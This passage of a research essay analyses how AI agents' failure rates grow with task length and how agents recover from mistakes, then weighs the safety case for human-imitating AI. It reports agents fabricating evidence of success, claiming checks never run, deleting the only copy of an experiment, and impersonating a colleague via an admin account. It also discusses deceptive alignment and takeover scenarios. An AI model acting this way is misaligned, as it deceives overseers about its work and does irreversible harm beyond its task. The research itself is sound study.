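An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. These figures follow from LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, if n is the number of minutes instead of the number of steps.

The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's first study, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which the agent must get right, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

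People did better than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts that they would complete about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as about 6%, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, which is a slower decline than a constant hazard produces.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another explanation he offered is that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

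### The Weibull comparison

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard formula in survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^a)

If the shape parameter a equals 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if a is below 1, and rises if a is above 1.

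Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every model and for people. Leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, while the human shape was about 0.37. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard falls by about 35% at a shape of 0.37, 24% at 0.6, and 7% at 0.9. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human one. Hamilton inferred that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, and suggested that people may correct errors better than models do.

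In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepted this evidence against his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded by the fitted shape being below 1 for every model, rather than by the better fit, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. He concluded that there still seemed to be an important gap between people and agents on long tasks.

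The table shows what these shapes imply for a person and several agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape of the fitted curve | Success at 6 minutes | At 1 hour | At 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.6 (agents, lower end) | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9 (agents, upper end) | 92% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |

On eight-hour tasks, the person succeeds more than twice as often as the best of these agents and about 57 times as often as an agent with a constant hazard. On six-minute tasks, the order reverses and the person does worst. A low shape parameter means that success depends less on task length, which here helps the person on long tasks and hurts on short ones.

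The human curve is implausible for very short tasks. With a shape parameter of 0.37 and a horizon of one hour, a person would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than about 0.04 seconds. People do many longer things more reliably than that, so the curve cannot literally describe how they make errors over time. The data also do not favour the Weibull formula over METR's. Hamilton found that each formula fitted better for seven of the models. The two nearly agree in the middle of the range but, as Ord notes, the Weibull formula gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's.

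### The same curve without recovery

Suppose a bookkeeping agent never recovers from an error, and its hazard rate stays constant throughout each job. At every job length, half its jobs are easy and half are hard. Its success rate halves with every additional eight hours of job length on easy jobs, and with every additional fifteen minutes on hard ones.

| Length of job | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
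|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 6% | 49% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 0.4% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% |

Overall success falls to about half in the first hour, then takes seven more hours to halve again. The agent's hazard is constant within each job, but anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that it drops sharply as a job goes on. The agent fails nearly all the hard jobs that last an hour or more, so nearly all its successes on longer jobs are on easy ones, where its hazard is low. Although the agent corrects none of its errors, its 25% success rate at eight hours is close to the 22% of the human curve.

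Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) worked out which curves it could explain in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A suitable mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, would produce exactly METR's curve when β is 1 or less. The same is true of every Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, which includes all of Hamilton's fits. For METR's curve, this is easy to check from the two horizons, because β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

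Zhao then let the hazard change within each task. In this model, every task has a difficulty Z, and an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the shape within a single task. A fitted Weibull curve with shape a can come from any k that is at least a, given the right spread of difficulties. The human shape of 0.37 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.37), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). More data of the same kind would make the estimate of a more precise but would not narrow down k any further.

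So the gap between people and agents could come entirely from differences in how much task difficulty varies for each group. Some tasks may be impossible for a person who lacks a particular skill but easy for anyone who has it, which would make success depend less on length. The human curve also pools many people, which adds variation and lowers the fitted shape parameter, while each agent's curve describes one model. Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, so a different group might have produced a different curve.

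The shape of the human hazard curve also depends on what counts as a failure. People may fail because they made an error and missed it, ran out of time, or saw early on that the task was beyond them and gave up. If someone who quits an eight-hour task after ten minutes counts as a failure, the hazard will look high at the start and low afterwards, even if nobody corrected any errors. Neither Ord nor Hamilton separates human failures by cause, so we cannot tell from the curve's shape how well people correct errors.

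*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about treating task length as time at risk. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If task length were time at risk, this would mean that an agent that survives the first 2 minutes almost never fails in the next 28. More likely, the short and long tasks in that range differ in other ways that affect how difficult they are for AI systems.

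### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task several times helps to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the agent has a 50% chance on every run, but 50% of the time if it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. The more the runs agree, the more the tasks must differ. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

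Zhao showed how to get from this agreement to the shape within a task. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the chance for one, which doubles the exponent in the formula above. Multiplying the length of the task by 2^(1/k) doubles it too. Averaged over all tasks, this gives

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as a two-hour task once, because either way it faces two hours at the same risk. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so completing one two-hour task is easier than completing a one-hour task twice. If the hazard rises, it is harder. In general, completing a task twice is as hard as completing a single task that is 1/k doublings longer, where 1/k is above 1 for a falling hazard and below 1 for a rising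 one.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. The older has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1 in either release, so there was no clear sign of a hazard that falls within a task. The hazard could still fall, since the intervals may have been too wide to detect it.

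For the strongest models, with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard. The table counts the strong models with such intervals. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, GPT-5's estimate in the older release was 0.30. On that estimate, GPT-5 would complete a one-hour task twice in a row about as often as a single 74-minute task.

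| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

The result is much less stable in the newer release. Most strong models appear to have a rising hazard when all tasks are analysed together, but none clearly does when tasks with measured and estimated times are analysed separately. The smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all models with enough data, the median of 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Mixing the two kinds of task, or errors in the human times, could explain the difference, but Zhao could not determine which did.

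### The assumptions behind the reanalysis

Zhao's method assumes that nothing links two runs of a task except the task itself. If a server fault makes all the runs in a batch fail, their agreement will look like a difference in difficulty and make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. Those comparisons still assume that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun based on how earlier runs had gone.

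The method also assumes that the spread of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks, and the estimates rely on METR's curve having the right form. Random errors in the recorded human times, by contrast, would make a rising hazard harder to detect. Zhao lists these conditions and says the data cannot verify them.

The interpretation depends most on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task which takes a person one hour carries the same risk as the first hour of a longer task. METR's tasks are all different, so its data don't include the same task at two lengths. Longer tasks can also involve different work. Closing a year's accounts, for example, requires decisions about depreciation and tax that the monthly closings don't. If longer tasks are harder than their human completion times suggest, an agent's success rate will fall faster than a constant hazard predicts, even if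 its risk of failure never rises during any one task. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit this explanation as well as they fit compounding errors.

### What the curves can show about recovery

Even a reliable estimate of the survival curve's shape within a task would not measure recovery directly. In Wang and colleagues' three-state model, survival declines exponentially even with repair, so better repair lengthens the horizon but barely changes the curve's shape. A long horizon may reflect either good recovery or a low error rate, since the score records only whether the agent finished the task.

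Likewise, the hazard can fall for reasons other than recovery, such as when most failures come from misunderstanding the instructions at the start. This is close to Hamilton's own description of people who get through the first few minutes. A rising hazard might come from self-conditioning or, as in Serval's ledger task, from length and clutter. METR's success rates cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

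The agents in these comparisons are also not pure imitators. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to trial-and-error training. The data include GPT-2, which was trained only to predict text, but it failed so many tasks that Hamilton considered its shape probably uninterpretable, and Zhao excluded its intervals from the counts. To compare an imitator with the people it imitates, researchers would need a model trained only on human behaviour that can complete a good share of long tasks, and repeated attempts by people of similar skill. They would also have to examine the runs to see which errors each side noticed and repaired.

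## What happens in an agent's run after its first mistake?

AI agents that make a serious mistake in a long task usually fail. In software repair, however, where tests expose many errors, most runs with a serious mistake still succeed. The records of failed runs often contain evidence of the mistake that no agent used. The studies cover only AI agents, so they don't show whether people would recover more often on the same tasks.

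To see what happened during a run and not just how it ended, researchers have to read the trajectory, the full chronological record of what the agent saw and did.

### Waiting for a reply

Wang and colleagues, who used a three-state model to show how much recovery matters, describe one such record from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was using an administrator's account in the company chat, and it changed the name on that account to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

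For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing and had not changed the account name back. Two of the results it received showed what had gone wrong, but it never flagged a problem.

The text language models learn from must contain many examples of people who get no reply and then write again or check the address. It probably contains few examples of someone who has renamed their own account after the person they are looking for. Like the invented supplier in the bookkeeping job, this is a situation the agent created for itself. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have fixed it either, because the wrong name was in the company's system, not just in the agent's memory.

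### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

To see how failures develop more generally, Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 95 other failed runs in full. In most of them, several agents worked together to answer a question. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did about it.

Faults usually occurred early. In the larger of two collections, which had 88 runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had carried out.

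In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of these (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on without acting on it. One agent whose job was to check an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

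Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the false belief that caused the problem, so the problem came back in a different form.

These results can't give a recovery rate, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded only faults that led to the failure. This excluded most successful repairs, but some still appear in their data. In 11 runs, people who had labelled the same collection earlier blamed a step before the fault Claude had chosen. In most of these runs, the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of another one.

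In about 16 of the 95 runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent before it could finish, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written.

The annotation is another weakness, because Wang and colleagues have not yet compared Claude's labels with those of people following the same instructions. Claude chose the step that people had blamed in 45% of the 88 runs, though the two labels answer slightly different questions. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the similar task of naming the exact step of the first mistake in failed runs. The best got 27% right in software repair and 32% in command-line work. The models did better on short scientific runs, where the best got 63% right, and many of the runs Claude annotated were also short.

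### How often do agents succeed after a mistake?

Rahman and colleagues also measured recovery, using 2,518 runs that included successes. Of these, 1,851 involved command-line tasks, 565 involved repairs to real software and 102 involved analyses of biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. A decision counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. If the agent still completed the task, the run counted as a recovery.

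Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, but the rate was 72% in software repair and 19% in command-line work. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test reveals an error and a passing test confirms the correction, while command-line tasks often provide neither. They found the same general pattern with all four kinds of surrounding software they examined. However, they call the recovery results directional because the samples were smaller than for their other findings, and they mark some of the recovery analysis as pending.

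Two other studies allow a rough comparison. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 command-line runs by seven models. Of these, 610 succeeded, and in 71% of the successful runs the agent had recovered from at least one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,790 runs in which agents searched for information to answer difficult questions, and found errors in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones.

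The last two rates in the table follow from these published shares.

| Study and task | What counts as a mistake | Share of runs with a mistake that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, software repair | A wrong decision that leads away from a solution | 72% |
| Rahman and colleagues, command line | The same | 19% |
| Zhao and colleagues, command line | Any error in a successful run, or the decisive error in a failed one | about 27% |
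| Wang, Feng and colleagues, research | A wrong or unsupported judgement that affects the answer | about 27% |

How often researchers find mistakes in successful runs depends heavily on how they define a mistake. Rahman and colleagues found one in 23% of successful command-line runs, while Zhao and colleagues found one in 71%, although the two studies used the same benchmark and some of the same runs. Zhao and colleagues also counted smaller errors that the agent soon corrected.

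Wang, Feng and colleagues' annotators did not label a mistake as an error if the agent had recovered from it, so the 36.9% research figure is not really a recovery rate. It leaves out many successful repairs and includes runs in which the agent reached the right answer despite a claim it had never supported.

An agent can also do lasting damage in a run that counts as solved. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues found between 3 and 14 solved runs that included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI model judged the runs.

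None of these rates measures r, the three-state model's chance per step of repairing an error. An agent may repair its first mistake and still fail, either because of a later mistake or because it can't do the rest of the task. Rahman and colleagues' recovery rate also excludes the 43% of failed runs in which they found no single decisive mistake and the failure built up gradually.

### When does a mistake become final?

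Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of their 1,184 failed runs: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never made a correct recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each one.

Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no return by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. The difference of about five steps between the first two medians overstates the time agents typically had to recover, because a few runs stayed recoverable for a long time. In 239 runs, recovery remained possible for more than ten steps.

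Zhao and colleagues located the point of no return by looking back at what the agent did during the run, and they say that recovery may still have been possible afterwards. A more capable agent, or a person, might have rescued many of these runs.

Decisive mistakes can also come later in a run. In the failed software repairs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median run lasted 23 steps. A mistake also looks earlier as a share of the run if the agent keeps working long after it has lost any real chance of success, as the table shows most of Zhao and colleagues' agents did.

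| What the agent mostly did after the point of no return | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or declared failure | 18% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Some agents detected that something was wrong but misidentified the cause, so they tried to repair the wrong problem. These misdirected repairs accounted for 39% of all steps agents took after the point of no return. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

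Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, including some where the agent mostly did something else. In 84% of the failed runs with fabrication, it began at or after the point of no return, so it was mostly a response to failure and not its cause.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In Rahman and colleagues' software repair tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would a single false belief that makes every later step wrong, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

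### Visible and silent errors

A mistyped command usually produces an immediate error message, but a false belief produces none, and every later action may look reasonable. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 57.9% of decisive errors came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information available to the agent. The most common single cause was acting on an unchecked assumption, at 30.7%. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment.

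In one example, an agent running GPT-5 had to build a website inside a particular folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without printing anything. The agent treated the lack of output as success and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work.

A visible error message doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Another agent, running Gemini, had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights. It got an error that the program could not be found, which meant only that `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded instead that it lacked permission for the task, and it built the folder somewhere else.

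Zhao and colleagues tested how much harder silent errors are to detect. They gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run had already passed its point of no return. They gave the model only the task's name in one version of the test and added the task's main requirements in the other. The table shows the share of lost runs that the model identified.

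| Cause of the decisive error | Task name only | With the main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

Giving the model the requirements hardly helped it recognise runs lost to obstacles in the environment, which tend to show up in the agent's own behaviour. It helped much more with false assumptions and ignored requirements, because nothing looks wrong unless the reader knows what should have happened. Even with the requirements, the model recognised only 28.8% of lost runs overall, and it rarely gave a warning before a run became unrecoverable.

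Omissions can be especially hard to see. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to collect application documents. One applicant had sent a revised CV, and a declaration he had already supplied was still valid. The agent saved only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It later found nothing wrong because it checked only the files it had saved. The nurses in Barker's study also failed to notice the doses they had not given.

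Many silent errors arise when an agent decides what to believe. Wang, Feng and colleagues' annotators found errors in 2.9% of the stretches where agents were searching for information, 60.5% of those where they were choosing between possible answers, and 51.8% of those where they were writing up the final answer. A failed search does little harm if the agent recognises that it failed. Treating a weakly supported answer as established does more harm, because later steps then rely on it.

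### Does noticing a mistake help?

Rahman and colleagues found that, within each kind of task, agents had similar completion rates whether or not they noticed their first mistake. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, judging by their written reasoning. They completed 76% of repairs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In command-line work, agents noticed most of their mistakes, but they completed only 18% of tasks when they had noticed the mistake and 16% when they had not.

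Detection may still be useful. A failing test can lead an agent to correct a line of code without writing that it made a mistake. An agent may also write that something is wrong without knowing what. AI models judged whether the agent had noticed its mistake, and this measure doesn't distinguish a vague remark from an accurate diagnosis. When nothing visible had gone wrong, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

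Zhao and colleagues found a much larger difference in how agents responded to error signals. These signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond, while failed runs often passed the point of no return before any signal appeared. Even so, both studies suggest that finding the cause of an error and acting on it matters more for recovery than remarking that something is wrong.

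### Errors that surface much later

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of recovery from errors that stay hidden for a long time. (A different team developed the robot method RaC.) They first ran six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long desktop tasks that often involved several applications. They knew the correct value at every stage of each task, so they could trace a failure back to the action that caused it.

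In 619 failed runs, 78.1% of the errors became evident three or more steps after the action that caused them, and the median delay was 17 steps. For example, a user asked an agent running the model Kimi-K3 for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 and went on without it. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

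For the test, Hu, Li and colleagues recreated the computer's state at the moment of the error and every five steps after it, up to 25 steps. They corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each case contained only one. They then had an agent take over, presenting the earlier actions as its own and giving no warning that anything was wrong. This produced 2,250 test cases from 100 tasks.

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any of the six delays. With three attempts at each case, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. Skill at the ordinary task did not guarantee recovery. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

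Limited memory may be part of the reason. The agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the one showing the mistake might be gone by the time its effects appeared, while the wrong value remained in a file or database. A bookkeeper who finds a strange total in June can recheck the March invoice, but she first has to suspect that the error is there.

These low rates apply only to errors from runs that failed, so the test excluded errors that the original agent had corrected. At least one case was still recoverable. A smaller model that Hu, Li and colleagues had trained on successful recoveries took over the Sweetgreen order just after the mistake, detected the error and recovered from it.

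### What would a comparison with people need?

The rates in this section all describe AI agents and have no direct human counterpart. METR gave people and agents the same tasks but compared only their results. Allwood's experiment on statistics problems measured how often people noticed their errors, not how often they went on to solve the problem, so comparing its detection rate with Rahman and colleagues' recovery rate would not show whether people or agents recover better.

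A fair comparison would give people and agents the same starting files, tools and instructions. An agent can repeat a task with no memory of the last attempt, but a person can't, so each task would need several people of similar skill. Annotators would have to read both successful and failed runs without knowing how each run ended or, as far as possible, whether a person or an agent produced it. Otherwise they might look harder for mistakes in runs they knew had failed.

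Researchers comparing agents with people would also need a definition of a mistake that applies equally to both. A record of completed commands, for example, would miss the wrong key presses that people cancel almost at once. To measure whether each side notices its mistakes, researchers would have to ask the people to think aloud, because agents usually write down some of their reasoning and people usually don't.

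Even then, people and agents would make different mistakes, and some mistakes are harder to repair than others. Hu, Li and colleagues' method may offer a way to control for this, because it can recreate the exact state that an agent's error left behind. Researchers could ask skilled people to take over from there, again without a warning. If people usually completed the task, the agent had failed to repair a repairable error. The mistake itself was the main problem if people usually failed too.

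This would measure recoverability in Ross and colleagues' sense. Researchers could also reverse the test by having agents take over after a person's mistake. If an agent repaired people's errors about as well as people did, but not its own, it would have learned to recover from the mistakes that demonstrations contain but not from the ones they leave out.

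## What does this mean for the safety case for human-imitating AI?

An imitator that can't repair its mistakes will often fail at long tasks, but that alone doesn't make it dangerous. The safety argument from imitation is strongest for disasters that take long, skilled effort to cause, and weakest for harm that a single wrong action can cause. Better error recovery makes an imitator safer only if the imitator returns to human aims when it recovers. Having the imitator ask a person for help when it is uncertain has good theoretical support, but the guarantees depend on assumptions that real systems are unlikely to meet.

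### The argument from imitation

In the online post *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they typed in response. Engineers would train a system to imitate the group's responses, stop training once they were satisfied, and run many copies much faster than a person thinks. Cohen thought the copies would be safe to run if the system was trained on enough recordings, and he asked whether they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

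Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take control and let humanity die out, because it will probably imitate people well. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any person. They contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

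This argument covers only the risk of extinction. An AI that faithfully imitates a dishonest bookkeeper would still steal, and even one that imitates an honest bookkeeper would get the insurance entry wrong.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter accepted its conclusion but not its reasoning, arguing that imitators are safe mainly because they won't be very powerful. The commenter suggested that people may have wanted total control but been unable to take it. They would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Another participant replied that people usually gain power gradually, that many imitators would hold one another in check, and that hardly anyone would want extinction. Both were guessing how people would act in a situation that no demonstration contains.

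### Which disasters depend on small errors staying small?

Suppose a disaster has probability p when the demonstrator does the whole task, and the imitator departs at least once from what she would have done in a share d of runs. Then

P(disaster with the imitator) ≤ p + d

When the imitator never departs from the demonstrator's behavior, the task goes as it would have with the demonstrator. The bound treats every other run as the worst case. On a long task, the probability of at least one departure, d, can be large even if the imitator rarely departs at any one step. The bound is then almost useless, however careful the demonstrator is. A tighter bound requires knowing what the imitator does after it departs.

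This matters less for disasters that take sustained skill. Taking control of humanity would require many well-chosen actions, often against opposition. Unrelated errors are very unlikely to produce such a series of actions, and an imitator whose errors accumulate would probably fail to carry it out. This reasoning doesn't hold if the errors all push in the same direction, as they might if the imitator had learned the wrong goal.

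Other harms take only one wrong action, such as sending the year's wages to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a file. A longer task gives the imitator more chances to do something like this. If it instead answers one question at a time, and a person reads each answer before using it, errors have much less chance to build up.

### The case that recovery rescues the argument

A defender of the argument can point out that people also stray from their plans and recover. The bookkeeper wants accurate accounts, and she works towards them from wherever her mistakes have left her rather than following a fixed list of entries. An imitator that had learned what she was trying to achieve could do the same, even from a state she never reached. It would still depart from her path in most long runs, but few of these departures would end badly.

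An AI that imitates a person can inherit their error recovery only if it learns their aims as well as their habits. For example, successful demonstrations alone did not teach Ge and colleagues' robots to recover from errors. Language models learn from far more varied behaviour, which may teach them more about what people are trying to do, but they leave many of their own errors uncorrected.

### When the imitator leaves familiar situations

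David Krueger objects in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that the imitator's aims may also differ from the person's in ways that show up only in unfamiliar situations. People plan, so a system that imitates them well will probably learn to plan too, but it may not learn exactly the same process. For example, a person might look only a limited number of steps ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit.

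Suppose the bookkeeper would give up on a £3 discrepancy after an hour, but she solved every discrepancy in the recordings within that time. As with the two drivers who never left their lane, the recordings don't show whether she has a limit. An AI that imitates her without learning the limit might spend weeks demanding records from every supplier.

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that the recordings of people would quickly rule out the most dangerous hypothesis, an unlimited, superhuman planner. Such a planner would try to take control of the world in pursuit of almost any goal, and the recorded people did not do this. Krueger called this a very good argument, but worried that a neural network might learn to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, which could create a dangerous period during training.

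Cohen's reply works best against extreme planners, whose behaviour would have looked different in nearly every recording. It works less well against an imitator that is merely too persistent, because the recordings may not include situations that test persistence. But that imitator's aims may still be close to human ones. Cohen argues that small or moderate errors about human values would not be catastrophic, because an imitator would have to misunderstand people very badly to treat them as indifferent to human life. Krueger himself acknowledged that mistakes in imitation "may be relatively harmless".

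Another participant in that discussion pointed out that even a perfect imitation might not be safe, because people themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. For example, nobody knows how a bookkeeper would behave if she learned that she was one of a million copies running at a thousand times normal speed.

### Could a dangerous aim arise inside the imitator?

Cohen and Hutter also reply to critics who think that part of an imitator could develop a goal of its own. One such argument is that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, and a part of the system that makes those choices might aim for accurate predictions and seek power over the world to get them. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is made. The simplest account of its own effects would cover only that computation,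 and would give it no reason to act on the outside world.

Another objection is that imitating people who plan requires some ability to plan, and that this ability could be used against us. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out, and that imitating people requires planning only as well as they do.

In a third argument, known as deceptive alignment, a part of the network with its own goal imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues the goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this part would do nothing useful except approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would have the same effect, so training should tend to replace the scheming part. They say this argument is not conclusive because it depends on how developers design the network.

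The argument most relevant to long tasks comes from a story by Gwern Branwen. An imitator of human text might treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continue the story by taking over the world. This resembles the careless bookkeeper problem, in which a model's own errors change the kind of author it appears to imitate. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator is unlikely to make this mistake unless someone sets up such a story. Even then, they argue, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world.

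That reply is convincing about world domination but not about lesser harms. Plenty of people could write a workable plan for embezzling from a small company. If an imitator's early false entries made its ledger look like an embezzler's, the most human-like continuation might be more embezzlement.

### Errors that disable their own check

An imitator can't reliably catch an error if it checks its work using the same false belief that caused the error. Suppose it gets 1% of entries wrong, and each check misses 10% of errors, independently of the others. One check leaves 0.1% of entries wrong, and two leave 0.01%. But if half the errors come from a false belief that the imitator also relies on in every check, every check misses them. One check then leaves 0.55% of entries wrong, two leave 0.505%, and further checks can't bring the rate below 0.5%.

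The same problem affects an imitator's aims. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argued that an imitator with slightly wrong values would probably not know it. To represent the difference, it would need an accurate model of human values as well as its own, and if it had the accurate model, it could use that to imitate people better. Cohen offered this as reassurance, since an imitator is less likely to work against people over a difference it can't detect. But the imitator also can't correct a difference it can't detect, because it would judge its actions by the wrong values.

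An imitator that shared only its human demonstrator's blind spots would be no worse than the demonstrator. The greater concern is errors that the imitator makes and the demonstrator doesn't. Running many copies of one imitator adds to this concern because they all start with the same misconceptions, whereas human bookkeepers' misconceptions partly differ. Having one copy check another is therefore a weak safeguard. A bank statement or a person with separate information is a better one, as with the air traffic controllers who caught pilots' errors. Cohen also expected human operators to stay in control of the imitators, which would keep such a check in place.

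### Actions that cannot be undone

The ability to recover from errors doesn't help after an irreversible action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Under that assumption, a learner can experiment and aim for a low average error rate. But when one mistake can be a catastrophe, the total risk over the whole run has to be small.

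One paper studies a learner that can ask a demonstrator, called a mentor, what to do in its current situation. The learner never observes how risky its own actions are, so it can learn about safety only by asking. In the worst case, a learner that asks at a lower and lower rate as tasks get longer is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

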